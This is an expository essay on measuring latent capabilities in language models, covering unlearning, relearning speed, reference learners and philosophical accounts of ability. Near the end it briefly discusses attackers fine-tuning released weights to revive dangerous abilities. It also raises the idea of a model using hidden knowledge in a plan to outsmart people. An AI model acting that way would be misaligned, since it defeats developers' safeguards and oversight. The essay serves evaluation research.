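In machine unlearning research, the natural reference learner is a model retrained on everything except the deleted data. *Relearning time* is how long an unlearned model takes to regain its performance on those data. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2024) uses it as one test of whether a method protects privacy. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024), a survey, describes the *Anamnesis Index*, which divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of the retrained model. A value near 1 indicates successful unlearning. In the running example, the index would be 20,000 / 40,000 = 0.5, the inverse of the specific factor.

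Without that division, relearning time mixes general and specific savings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes a measure that sums the gap between the model's error and the best achievable error over all relearning steps. Tran and Woo interpret a short delay as leftover influence of the deleted data. They argue that models pretrained on relevant data learn faster than models with random weights, even when both start at similar accuracy. But models pretrained on irrelevant data often learn faster than models with random weights too.

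Their own mathematics also points to another cause. For gradient descent on a simple (convex) loss, they prove that

delay ≤ (largest curvature / smallest curvature) × (starting loss − best loss)

The first factor describes how hard the loss is to minimise from the current weights, regardless of what information the model contains. With a loss gap of 2, the limit is 20 if the ratio of curvatures is 10, and 200 if it is 100. The unlearning method adds random noise to the weights, partly to lengthen the delay. A long delay may therefore mean that the model has lost the information, or that its weights have become harder to train.

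*UNO* includes the retrained model and gets opposite results on two datasets. Image generators unlearned the digit 1 in one experiment and male faces in the other, then trained for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images. *UNO* measures how much the share of forgotten images in each generator's output rose, divided by the rise for a generator retrained without those images. On digits, this ratio was between 0 and 0.32 for six unlearning methods, so all of them relearned the digit more slowly than the retrained generator learned it. On faces, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 for four methods, so all of them relearned faster.

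The paper concludes that the generators had forgotten the digit but still encoded the male faces. But each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, and all the figures for a dataset share the same retrained generator. If that generator's run on faces was unusually slow, all four ratios would be too high.

Simple forgetting also doesn't easily explain the digit results. A generator that had lost all information about the digit but was otherwise undamaged should score about 1, not 0.3. Gradient ascent has the lowest score, 0. It raises the loss on the forgotten images, but it also wrecks the generator's ability to draw other digits. A damaged model learns slowly, which could hide information that is still there. One control would be to train both generators on a new letter that neither had seen. If the unlearned generator were slow to learn that too, the delay would be general.

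### Answers that return without relevant training

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also bring back material that a model seemed to have forgotten. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned unlearned language models on equal amounts of forgotten, retained or unrelated data. The forgotten data restored performance fastest, but the other two also helped. In some cases unlearning had damaged performance on everything, and fine-tuning repaired both the forgotten and the retained abilities. Fast relearning can therefore include repair of general damage as well as the return of specific knowledge.

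Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which kinds of harmless data bring back answers a model was trained to forget. Earlier work had concluded that data on the same topic work best, but it had used datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones gave the model more training steps. Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. The score measured how much wording an answer shared with the original model's answer, so part of this recovery could just be the model writing normal sentences again.

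Another of their experiments used a stricter test, counting an answer as recovered only if it contained the author's exact full name. The model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned those about ten of them. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning with one method, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none.

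This result is good evidence that the names were still in the weights, because nobody can work out an invented name from other authors' names, and the odds of guessing it are negligible. The questions about the forgotten authors worked less well, even though they contained those authors' names. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence form matters more than a shared topic.

An evaluator can use the same idea to rule out teaching altogether, by fine-tuning on data that carry no information about the answer. General learning speed then does not matter, because the model has nothing relevant to learn. This works best for arbitrary facts, since it is much harder to be sure that a fine-tuning set contains nothing that could help build a skill such as finding software flaws.

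### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Researchers can also create a reference learner by removing a subject from the data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) does this with open-weight language models and presents filtering as a safeguard that is hard to undo by tampering with the finished model. A filtered model makes a good reference learner because it can share an unfiltered model's design, training recipe and nearly all of its data. If the unfiltered model needs far fewer examples than the filtered one to learn the removed subject, the likely reason is that it was pretrained on the removed documents.

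The filter has to remove all of the subject and nothing else. If it removes too much, such as general biology along with dangerous virology, the reference learner will be weaker at all of biology and general savings will look too small. If it leaves traces of the subject, the reference learner may already know some of it.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether traces of Python in their text data could explain the transfer they measured from text to Python. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They then added that much Python to the text. If the Python already there had fully explained the original result, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from ordinary text.

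That conclusion needs a further assumption. Each added character of Python was worth 3.5 characters in training from scratch. If hidden Python was worth as much, it would need to make up only 0.09% of the text to account for the whole effect. The experiment shows that counting characters is not enough, but it does not establish how much a small trace contributed.

Filtering is also practical only for capabilities that come from identifiable documents. No one could list all the documents from which a model learns to plan or to persuade people. Because a filtered reference learner requires a second pretraining run, researchers will usually have to use smaller models.

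### Testing on a capability known to be present

All of these comparisons need a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the capability is there. Without one, it is unclear how large specific savings should be. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide one in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by teaching a small transformer a skill, suppressing it and then measuring how fast it returns.

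Jain and colleagues first trained the transformer on several tasks involving strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter appears. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only the letter *b*, and in many runs it stopped counting *a* correctly. Finally, they fine-tuned it to count *a* again. Their reference learner had learned to count *b* but not *a*, so it already had much of the general ability to count letters.

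| Model | Steps to count a well | Speed relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference learner | 4,500 | 1 |
| Suppressed skill, b common in pretraining | 100–1,000 | 4.5–45 |
| Suppressed skill, b rare in pretraining | 3,000 | 1.5 |

These ratios are rough because the reference learner's figure is for perfect accuracy, which it reached only at the higher of two learning rates, while the 100–1,000 steps are when the other models began to do well. Even so, a skill that was certainly learned before produced specific factors from 1.5 to 45. The factor of 2 in the running example would be compatible with a latent capability, but it is small enough that a slightly weak reference learner could also produce it.

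Other tests supported the claim that the skill had survived. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, simple probes could still read the number of a's from the model's internal signals. In runs where the model had learned a shortcut for counting b's, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved its counting of a's. Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around an existing skill.

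They also repeated the experiment with language models that write simple stories. The models learned to include plot twists, were fine-tuned to stop, and then relearned to include them. The reference learner was pretrained on stories without twists, so it is a small example of a filtered-corpus model. The table shows the share of stories that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judged to have a twist, for the reference learner and the two suppressed models that started from the same score.

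| Steps of relearning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four other suppressed models started at 31% to 69%, so they had never fully stopped writing twists, which makes their quick recovery less informative. In the matched comparison, the suppressed models were ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the reference learner also improved quickly and caught up by the end. Almost all the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 16, so each may be based on only 16 stories, in which case 44% and 31% differ by two stories. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell lower in the suppressed models than it ever did in the reference learner.

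### What the model does on new cases

The counting experiments also show that a model can learn quickly without learning the intended task. In some experiments, every fine-tuning string had one more b than a, so a model that could already count a only had to add one. When b had been rare in pretraining, the models tended to learn this shortcut, and they failed on strings where the pattern did not hold. Testing them only on the fine-tuning data would have suggested that they had a latent ability to count b.

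Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore test how a model extrapolates from a small fine-tuning set. If the model has learned some underlying structure, its predictions for new inputs should follow that structure. Unlike the probes described above, this test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, examines the model's predictions after fine-tuning rather than its internal signals.

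One of their test cases is a walk along a line of five positions. The model sees sequences of steps to the right, steps to the left and pauses, always starting from position 1. "Right, right, left" and "pause, right, pause" both end at position 2. For each small fine-tuning set, Vafa and colleagues assign 0 or 1 to every position at random. The model trains on a few sequences with these labels and then predicts labels for new ones. Repeating this many times gives two scores:

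- The *same-state* score is high if sequences that end in the same position get the same prediction.
- The *different-state* score is high if sequences that end in different positions do not consistently get the same prediction.

Both scores are needed, because a model that always predicts 1 would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. They compared networks pretrained to predict moves with networks that started the small tasks from random weights. A score of 1 is perfect.

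| Network | Start | Line: same | Line: different | Othello: same | Othello: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Random | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | Random | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and at least about 90% of the time in Othello. But pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, and a network can predict a legal move without distinguishing between those boards.

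In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the orbits of simulated planets, and its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on the planets, using 1% of the true values for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different, meaningless formula for each group of systems they examined. A comparison model given the masses, positions and velocities as inputs recovered Newton's law every time.

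Measuring only how fast this transformer fitted the training forces would reveal little about whether it had discovered Newton's law. Extrapolation is a more specific test, because general ease of training does not favour the true rule over others. But a model with a prior for simple formulas might extrapolate correctly without having learned any physics, so this test needs a reference learner too. Failure does not prove that the information is absent, since fine-tuning may not use everything the weights contain. Still, in Othello, the networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more pieces.

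### How much the size of the savings shows

If general savings were always small, an evaluator could treat any very large factor as evidence of a latent capability, without careful controls. Results with artificial data seem to support that premise. In language modelling, brackets, other procedural data and cellular automata mostly gave factors below 2, and about 2.4 at best. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation can take a single example, but no artificial data has come close to replacing 100,000 examples with one in ordinary language modelling.

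Very large savings are therefore unlikely to come from the kinds of general benefit that brackets and automata provide. But those experiments used hundreds of millions or billions of tokens of later training, a scale at which pretraining reduces the data needed by the smallest factor. Natural text also contains explanations, lists, arguments and instructions for many tasks, which a bracket language lacks, so pretraining on it could produce much larger general savings.

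The results of Hernandez and colleagues give an idea of how large. They also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python, and fitted the same power law for effective data, D(T) = k × D(F)^α × N^β:

| Pretraining | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

In this comparison, the model pretrained on text and code is the one under test, and the model pretrained only on text is its reference learner. For models with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the fitted law predicts that text pretraining is equivalent to having about 470 times as much Python, and pretraining on text and code to having about 1,800 times as much. (For text, a single pair of measured curves gave roughly 1,000, so the fit is only approximate.) Devoting half the pretraining corpus to closely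 related languages such as C and Java therefore contributes a further factor of just under 4, compared with a factor in the hundreds from text alone.

But these figures compare what a fixed amount of Python is worth. Savings compare how much Python each model needs for the same performance, and that gives a very different split. According to the same law, the text model would need about 125 million characters to match the model with code after 300,000:

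| What the comparison holds fixed | Text model over scratch | Text and code over text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of Python | 470 | 3.8 | 1,800 |
| Performance | 4.4 | 415 | 1,800 |

The total is the same, but almost all of it has moved from the general part to the specific part. The text model gets most of its benefit from the first few characters of Python and little from each further one, so it needs an enormous amount of Python to catch up with a model that is slightly ahead. The fitted law may not hold for as much as 125 million characters, so the figure of 415 is uncertain. Still, an evaluator should measure the split at several performance thresholds, because a large specific factor can reflect a modest difference in what the models knew at the start.

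General savings can also be far larger than a factor of 470. Extending the law to a text-trained model the size of GPT-3, Hernandez and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on a single character of Python would make it as good as a model trained from scratch on 370 million characters. With 300 characters, the equivalent would be 2.8 times higher, at about a billion, a factor of over three million. They call this speculative because it goes far beyond the sizes they tested in both directions. Still, it shows that a very large factor need not mean that pretraining covered the target directly, though the test for hidden Python showed that some of the pretraining may have.

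Hernandez and colleagues tested only one pair of domains, English and Python, and did not vary the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes that amount in its formula:

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponents differ from those in the earlier law. G is the *transfer gap*, which limits how much pretraining can help because it stays the same as p grows and A × p^(−α) shrinks towards zero. A small G means that enough pretraining on one kind of data can replace most of the fine-tuning on another.

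The formula also shows how much a weak reference learner can distort the result. To reach a given loss, f must be proportional to (A × p^(−α) + G)^(1/β). As an invented example, let α and β both be 0.5, G be 1, and A × p^(−α) be 1 for the tested model. For a reference learner with a quarter as much pretraining data, A × p^(−α) would be 2, so it would need ((2 + 1) / (1 + 1))², or 2.25 times, as many fine-tuning examples. This factor is larger than the specific factor of 2 in the running example, and it would appear even if neither model had seen anything related to the task.

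## Whether being quick to learn a task counts as being able to do it

Dividing out general savings makes sense only if being quick to learn a task is different from being able to do it. Suppose researchers invent a type of logic puzzle that no pretraining data can have covered. A language model solves 9 of 200 test puzzles, even when the prompt explains the rules. After fine-tuning on 50 solved puzzles, it solves 190 of 200. A network trained from scratch needs 10,000 solved puzzles to do as well, so savings are 99.5%. People disagree a lot about whether the model could solve these puzzles before fine-tuning.

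*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adding chosen numbers to a model's internal signals while it runs. Under this definition, if no prompt or steering would have worked, the model lacked the capability, however few examples it needed to learn the task. But adding fixed numbers to a layer's output has the same effect as changing that layer's constant terms, and training can change those terms too. So whether a capability counts as latent depends on how someone alters the model as well as on what the model contains.

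### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophical idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's predictions. A model tries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions.

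The clause about trying is meant to exclude lucky successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding. An evaluator can check by changing 23 to 24 and by rewording the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the model is adding, only the first change should alter its answer.

On this account, what the puzzle model's 9 correct answers mean depends on how many puzzles it attempted. If it usually just restated the rules and made a real attempt at only 10 puzzles, it succeeded on 90% of its attempts, which suggests that it could already solve the puzzles before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning mainly made it try more often. If it attempted 180, its success rate was 5%, so it lacked the ability, unless a different prompt would have helped. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts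 very few problems, and 10 attempts would be weak evidence, especially if those puzzles were the easiest.

They identify a model by its design and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, whose success does not directly show what the first could do. But they accept that success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with, for example, the original training. This standard is as lenient as the Codex paper's, because training on 50 puzzles takes almost no computation compared with pretraining, whether the model is reviving an old ability or learning a new one.

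A long-standing objection to defining ability as succeeding if one tries is that someone may be unable to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Keith Lehrer's example of a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The person would take one if they chose to, but cannot make that choice, so it seems wrong to call them able to take one. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. They grant that such a model seems to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried.

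They reply with an amendment borrowed from other philosophers, on which a model can do a task when some action is practically open to it and it would do the task by trying that action. For a language model, they suggest measuring how open an action is by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. For instance, if the new puzzle is map colouring in disguise and the model readily colours maps, it could solve the puzzle by trying to colour a map, so it would count as able even if it never tried to solve the puzzle as such.

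The puzzle case raises a harder problem for this account, because someone could put the 50 solved puzzles in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. If the original model then solved new puzzles, it would count as able under Harding and Sharadin's definition, since an evaluator may vary the prompt. If the same 50 examples work only through fine-tuning, only the fine-tuned model counts as able. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that let a model simply repeat what the user has told it, but a model that works out a method from examples and applies it to new puzzles does more than repeat them.

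A defender could reply that prompting differs from fine-tuning because a prompted model uses its original weights both to work out the method and to apply it, whereas fine-tuning may build a procedure that those weights did not contain. This seems right, but the prompt then reveals an ability to solve the puzzles after seeing 50 examples, which is hard to distinguish from an ability to learn them.

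### The learner and the grammarian

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished two senses in which someone can be a potential knower. Every human being is a potential knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a potential knower in the second sense, because they can use their knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Both differ from someone who is using the knowledge now, for example to recognise a particular letter A.

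The learner gains knowledge through instruction, while the grammarian only has to start using knowledge they already have. Aristotle wrote that what brings about the second change "ought not to be called teaching but something else". Researchers who separate elicitation from teaching make much the same distinction. Aristotle also noted that the two kinds of potential have no separate names. We may say that a boy or a grown man could become a general, but we mean something different in each case.

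In *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, Bowin calls the change from being able to know to knowing a "first transition", to distinguish it from the change from knowing to contemplating. De Haas argues that Aristotle's stages of knowledge are distinct steps in a fixed order rather than larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. If so, a model that needs only 50 examples is still at the learner's stage, not 99.5% of the way to being able to solve the puzzles, though it will leave that stage quickly.

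Modern philosophers draw another distinction that is easy to confuse with Aristotle's. A trained tennis player has the *general ability* to serve even when miles from a court, and also has the *specific ability* when standing at the service line with a ball and racket. (These terms are unrelated to general and specific savings.) The player has already learned to serve in both situations, like Aristotle's grammarian. A beginner who could learn to serve in one lesson has neither ability.

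If the puzzle model attempted most of the puzzles and failed, it was like the beginner. A model behind a content filter that blocks every dangerous answer is more like the player without a racket. Harding and Sharadin say that such a model still has the ability, although the combined system of model and filter does not.

On this view, the puzzle model could learn to solve the puzzles but could not yet solve them. One objection is that a network with random weights can also learn the puzzles, given 10,000 examples, so placing both networks at the learner's stage ignores a 200-fold difference in how many examples they need.

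Readiness to learn comes in degrees, but there can still be a clear boundary between learning and knowing. A child who will read after a month of lessons is much closer to reading than one who will need three years, but neither can read today. Aristotle's contrast suggests a way to find the boundary, because the grammarian only needs an obstacle removed, while the learner needs instruction. An evaluator could fine-tune the model on solved puzzles of other types with the same answer format. If the model then solved the type being tested, that would suggest it already had the ability, much as unlearned models recovered the full names of invented authors after training on other authors' names. The test is less conclusive for puzzles than for names, because another type of puzzle might teach the model a step it was missing.

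### Capabilities made of shared parts

The problem with that test points to a third view, that capabilities are built from parts shared by many tasks. The experiments with transplanted attention layers also suggest this. If so, a model may have most of the parts of a capability before fine-tuning, and there may be no sharp line between having a capability and lacking it.

If this is right, there is no sharp line between general and specific savings either. Suppose that, of the 10,000 examples needed from scratch, 6,000 go to learning to read the puzzle's notation, 3,000 to learning to check whether an answer breaks a rule, 950 to learning to search through possible answers, and 50 to learning whatever is peculiar to this type of puzzle. The pretrained model has already learned everything except the last part. An evaluator picks a control task that also takes 10,000 examples from scratch.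 The control task requires some of the same skills as the puzzle, plus others, none of which the model has learned.

| Parts shared with the control task | Examples the model needs for the control task | General factor | Specific factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | 4,000 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Notation and rule checking | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Notation, rule checking and search | 50 | 200 | 1 |

Every row describes the same model and the same puzzle, and the two factors always multiply to 200, but the specific factor ranges from 1 to 80 depending on the control task. All of these results are valid. Rule checking is useful for some tasks and useless for others, so whether it counts as general depends on which tasks the evaluator has in mind. In practice, the amounts of training needed for each part would not add up so neatly, since learning one part often makes another easier.

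Someone who holds the graded view would instead ask how much the model still lacks. Program length, as used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, is one way to measure this, and it doesn't matter for that measure whether the 50 puzzles are put in the prompt or used for fine-tuning.

The best evidence against the graded view comes from Donoway and colleagues, whose results look more like two groups than a continuous range. They compared fine-tuning a whole model with training only a small set of weights, and measured how much information the small set could absorb before it fell clearly behind full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation and at more than 1 bit per trained weight in teaching. They put the difference at roughly a factor of 100 and think it suggests a fundamental distinction, though they say the theoretical basis for these thresholds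 is still an open question.

However, a task can move from one group to the other, as multiplication did when Donoway and colleagues taught it to a model beforehand. A model given half of that earlier training might fall between the groups, in which case the gap between them would reflect the choice of tasks and models. Varying the amount of earlier training in small steps would show whether any cases fall in the gap.

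The graded view is more convincing than either of the others for skills such as solving puzzles or writing programs, which draw on many shared parts. It works less well for arbitrary facts, such as the names of those invented authors, because no general skill can supply them.

### When general savings are part of the answer

Whether general savings need correcting depends on why someone is asking what a model can do. Some philosophers hold that the meaning of "can" always depends on context in this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief has stolen Jane's bike. Jane can ride her bike if we consider only her body and skills, but not if we also consider the theft. Similarly, the puzzle model can solve the puzzles if we allow it 50 training examples, but not if we hold its weights fixed.

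Critics object that a person's abilities should not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. A model's abilities need not depend on the speaker's interests. The number of puzzles the model solves with its present weights and the number of examples it needs to learn the rest are the same whoever is speaking, and the speaker's interests determine only which number is relevant.

If the task is dangerous and a developer is deciding whether to publish the model's weights, the developer needs to know how easily someone could give the model the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a few good examples or small changes to the weights are enough to unlock a broad capability, computing power may be the main barrier left. If 50 examples are enough, it makes no difference to an attacker whether they revive an old ability or teach a new one. General savings are therefore part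 of what the developer needs to measure and need no correction. An evaluator who divided them out, found a specific factor of 1 and reported that the model was safe to release would have made a serious mistake.

Training from scratch is also irrelevant to this question, because nobody with access to the pretrained model would start from random weights. The answer depends on the 50 examples and the computation needed to train on them, with the learning rate tuned as well as a determined attacker would tune it.

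Whether the savings come from a latent capability or from general learning speed still matters in one way, because an attacker has to find the training examples. Someone who cannot do the dangerous task themselves may have no correct solutions to train the model on. A model that merely learns fast needs those solutions, whereas a model with a latent capability may need only a good prompt or some harmless training data. An evaluator should therefore measure how much effort it takes to get the model to do the task, both with correct solutions and without them.

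### When general savings mislead

Other questions are about what the weights contain now. Chen and colleagues wanted to identify models that can give a better answer but do not. If an evaluator treated fast learning as proof of ability, the puzzle model would seem to have been able to give better answers to the 191 puzzles it got wrong, even if it had given the best answers it could. General savings would also mislead someone who wanted to know what pretraining had taught the model. Savings of 99.5% might suggest that the puzzles had leaked into the pretraining data, although the researchers had just invented them.

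In machine unlearning, whether savings from general learning speed should count depends on the purpose. If a developer has promised to remove someone's personal data, these savings mislead, because even a perfect removal would look like a failure when the model is compared with one that starts from random weights. But if the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, a model that regains it from 50 examples is not safe, even if every trace of the original material is gone.

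Commenters on Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, debated whether a model is capable of a task if it contains enough information to perform it. They were discussing a condition much like one in the Codex paper, which counts a model as having an ability if it can do another task that requires that ability. One commenter objected that outside observers can rarely know that the other task requires the ability. At most they can know that it requires some information from which the answer to the first task logically follows. The commenter argued that having such information is necessary but not sufficient for being capable of the first task.

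The number 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, 83 and 97, so anyone who knows the number has all the information needed to factor it, but they still have to find the factors. Similarly, the rules in the puzzle model's prompt were enough to determine every solution, but the model solved only 9 puzzles before fine-tuning.

Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that the condition requires assumptions about what happens inside the model. They suggested that having the information might still be close enough to having the ability if the worry is that a model could use the knowledge in a plan to outsmart people. The model might gain the ability with a little thought or learning. General learning speed would then be part of the danger, as it is with an attacker, except that the model could learn without anyone deciding to fine-tune it.

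The reply also raised the opposite possibility, that a model might plan using knowledge that neither prompts nor fine-tuning could get it to state. People have subconscious knowledge like this, which they can act on but cannot report or train themselves to report. The first commenter answered that doing arithmetic and outputting arithmetic are different tasks. Fine-tuning experiments usually measure how fast a model learns to output answers, so they could show small savings even if the model already uses the knowledge internally.
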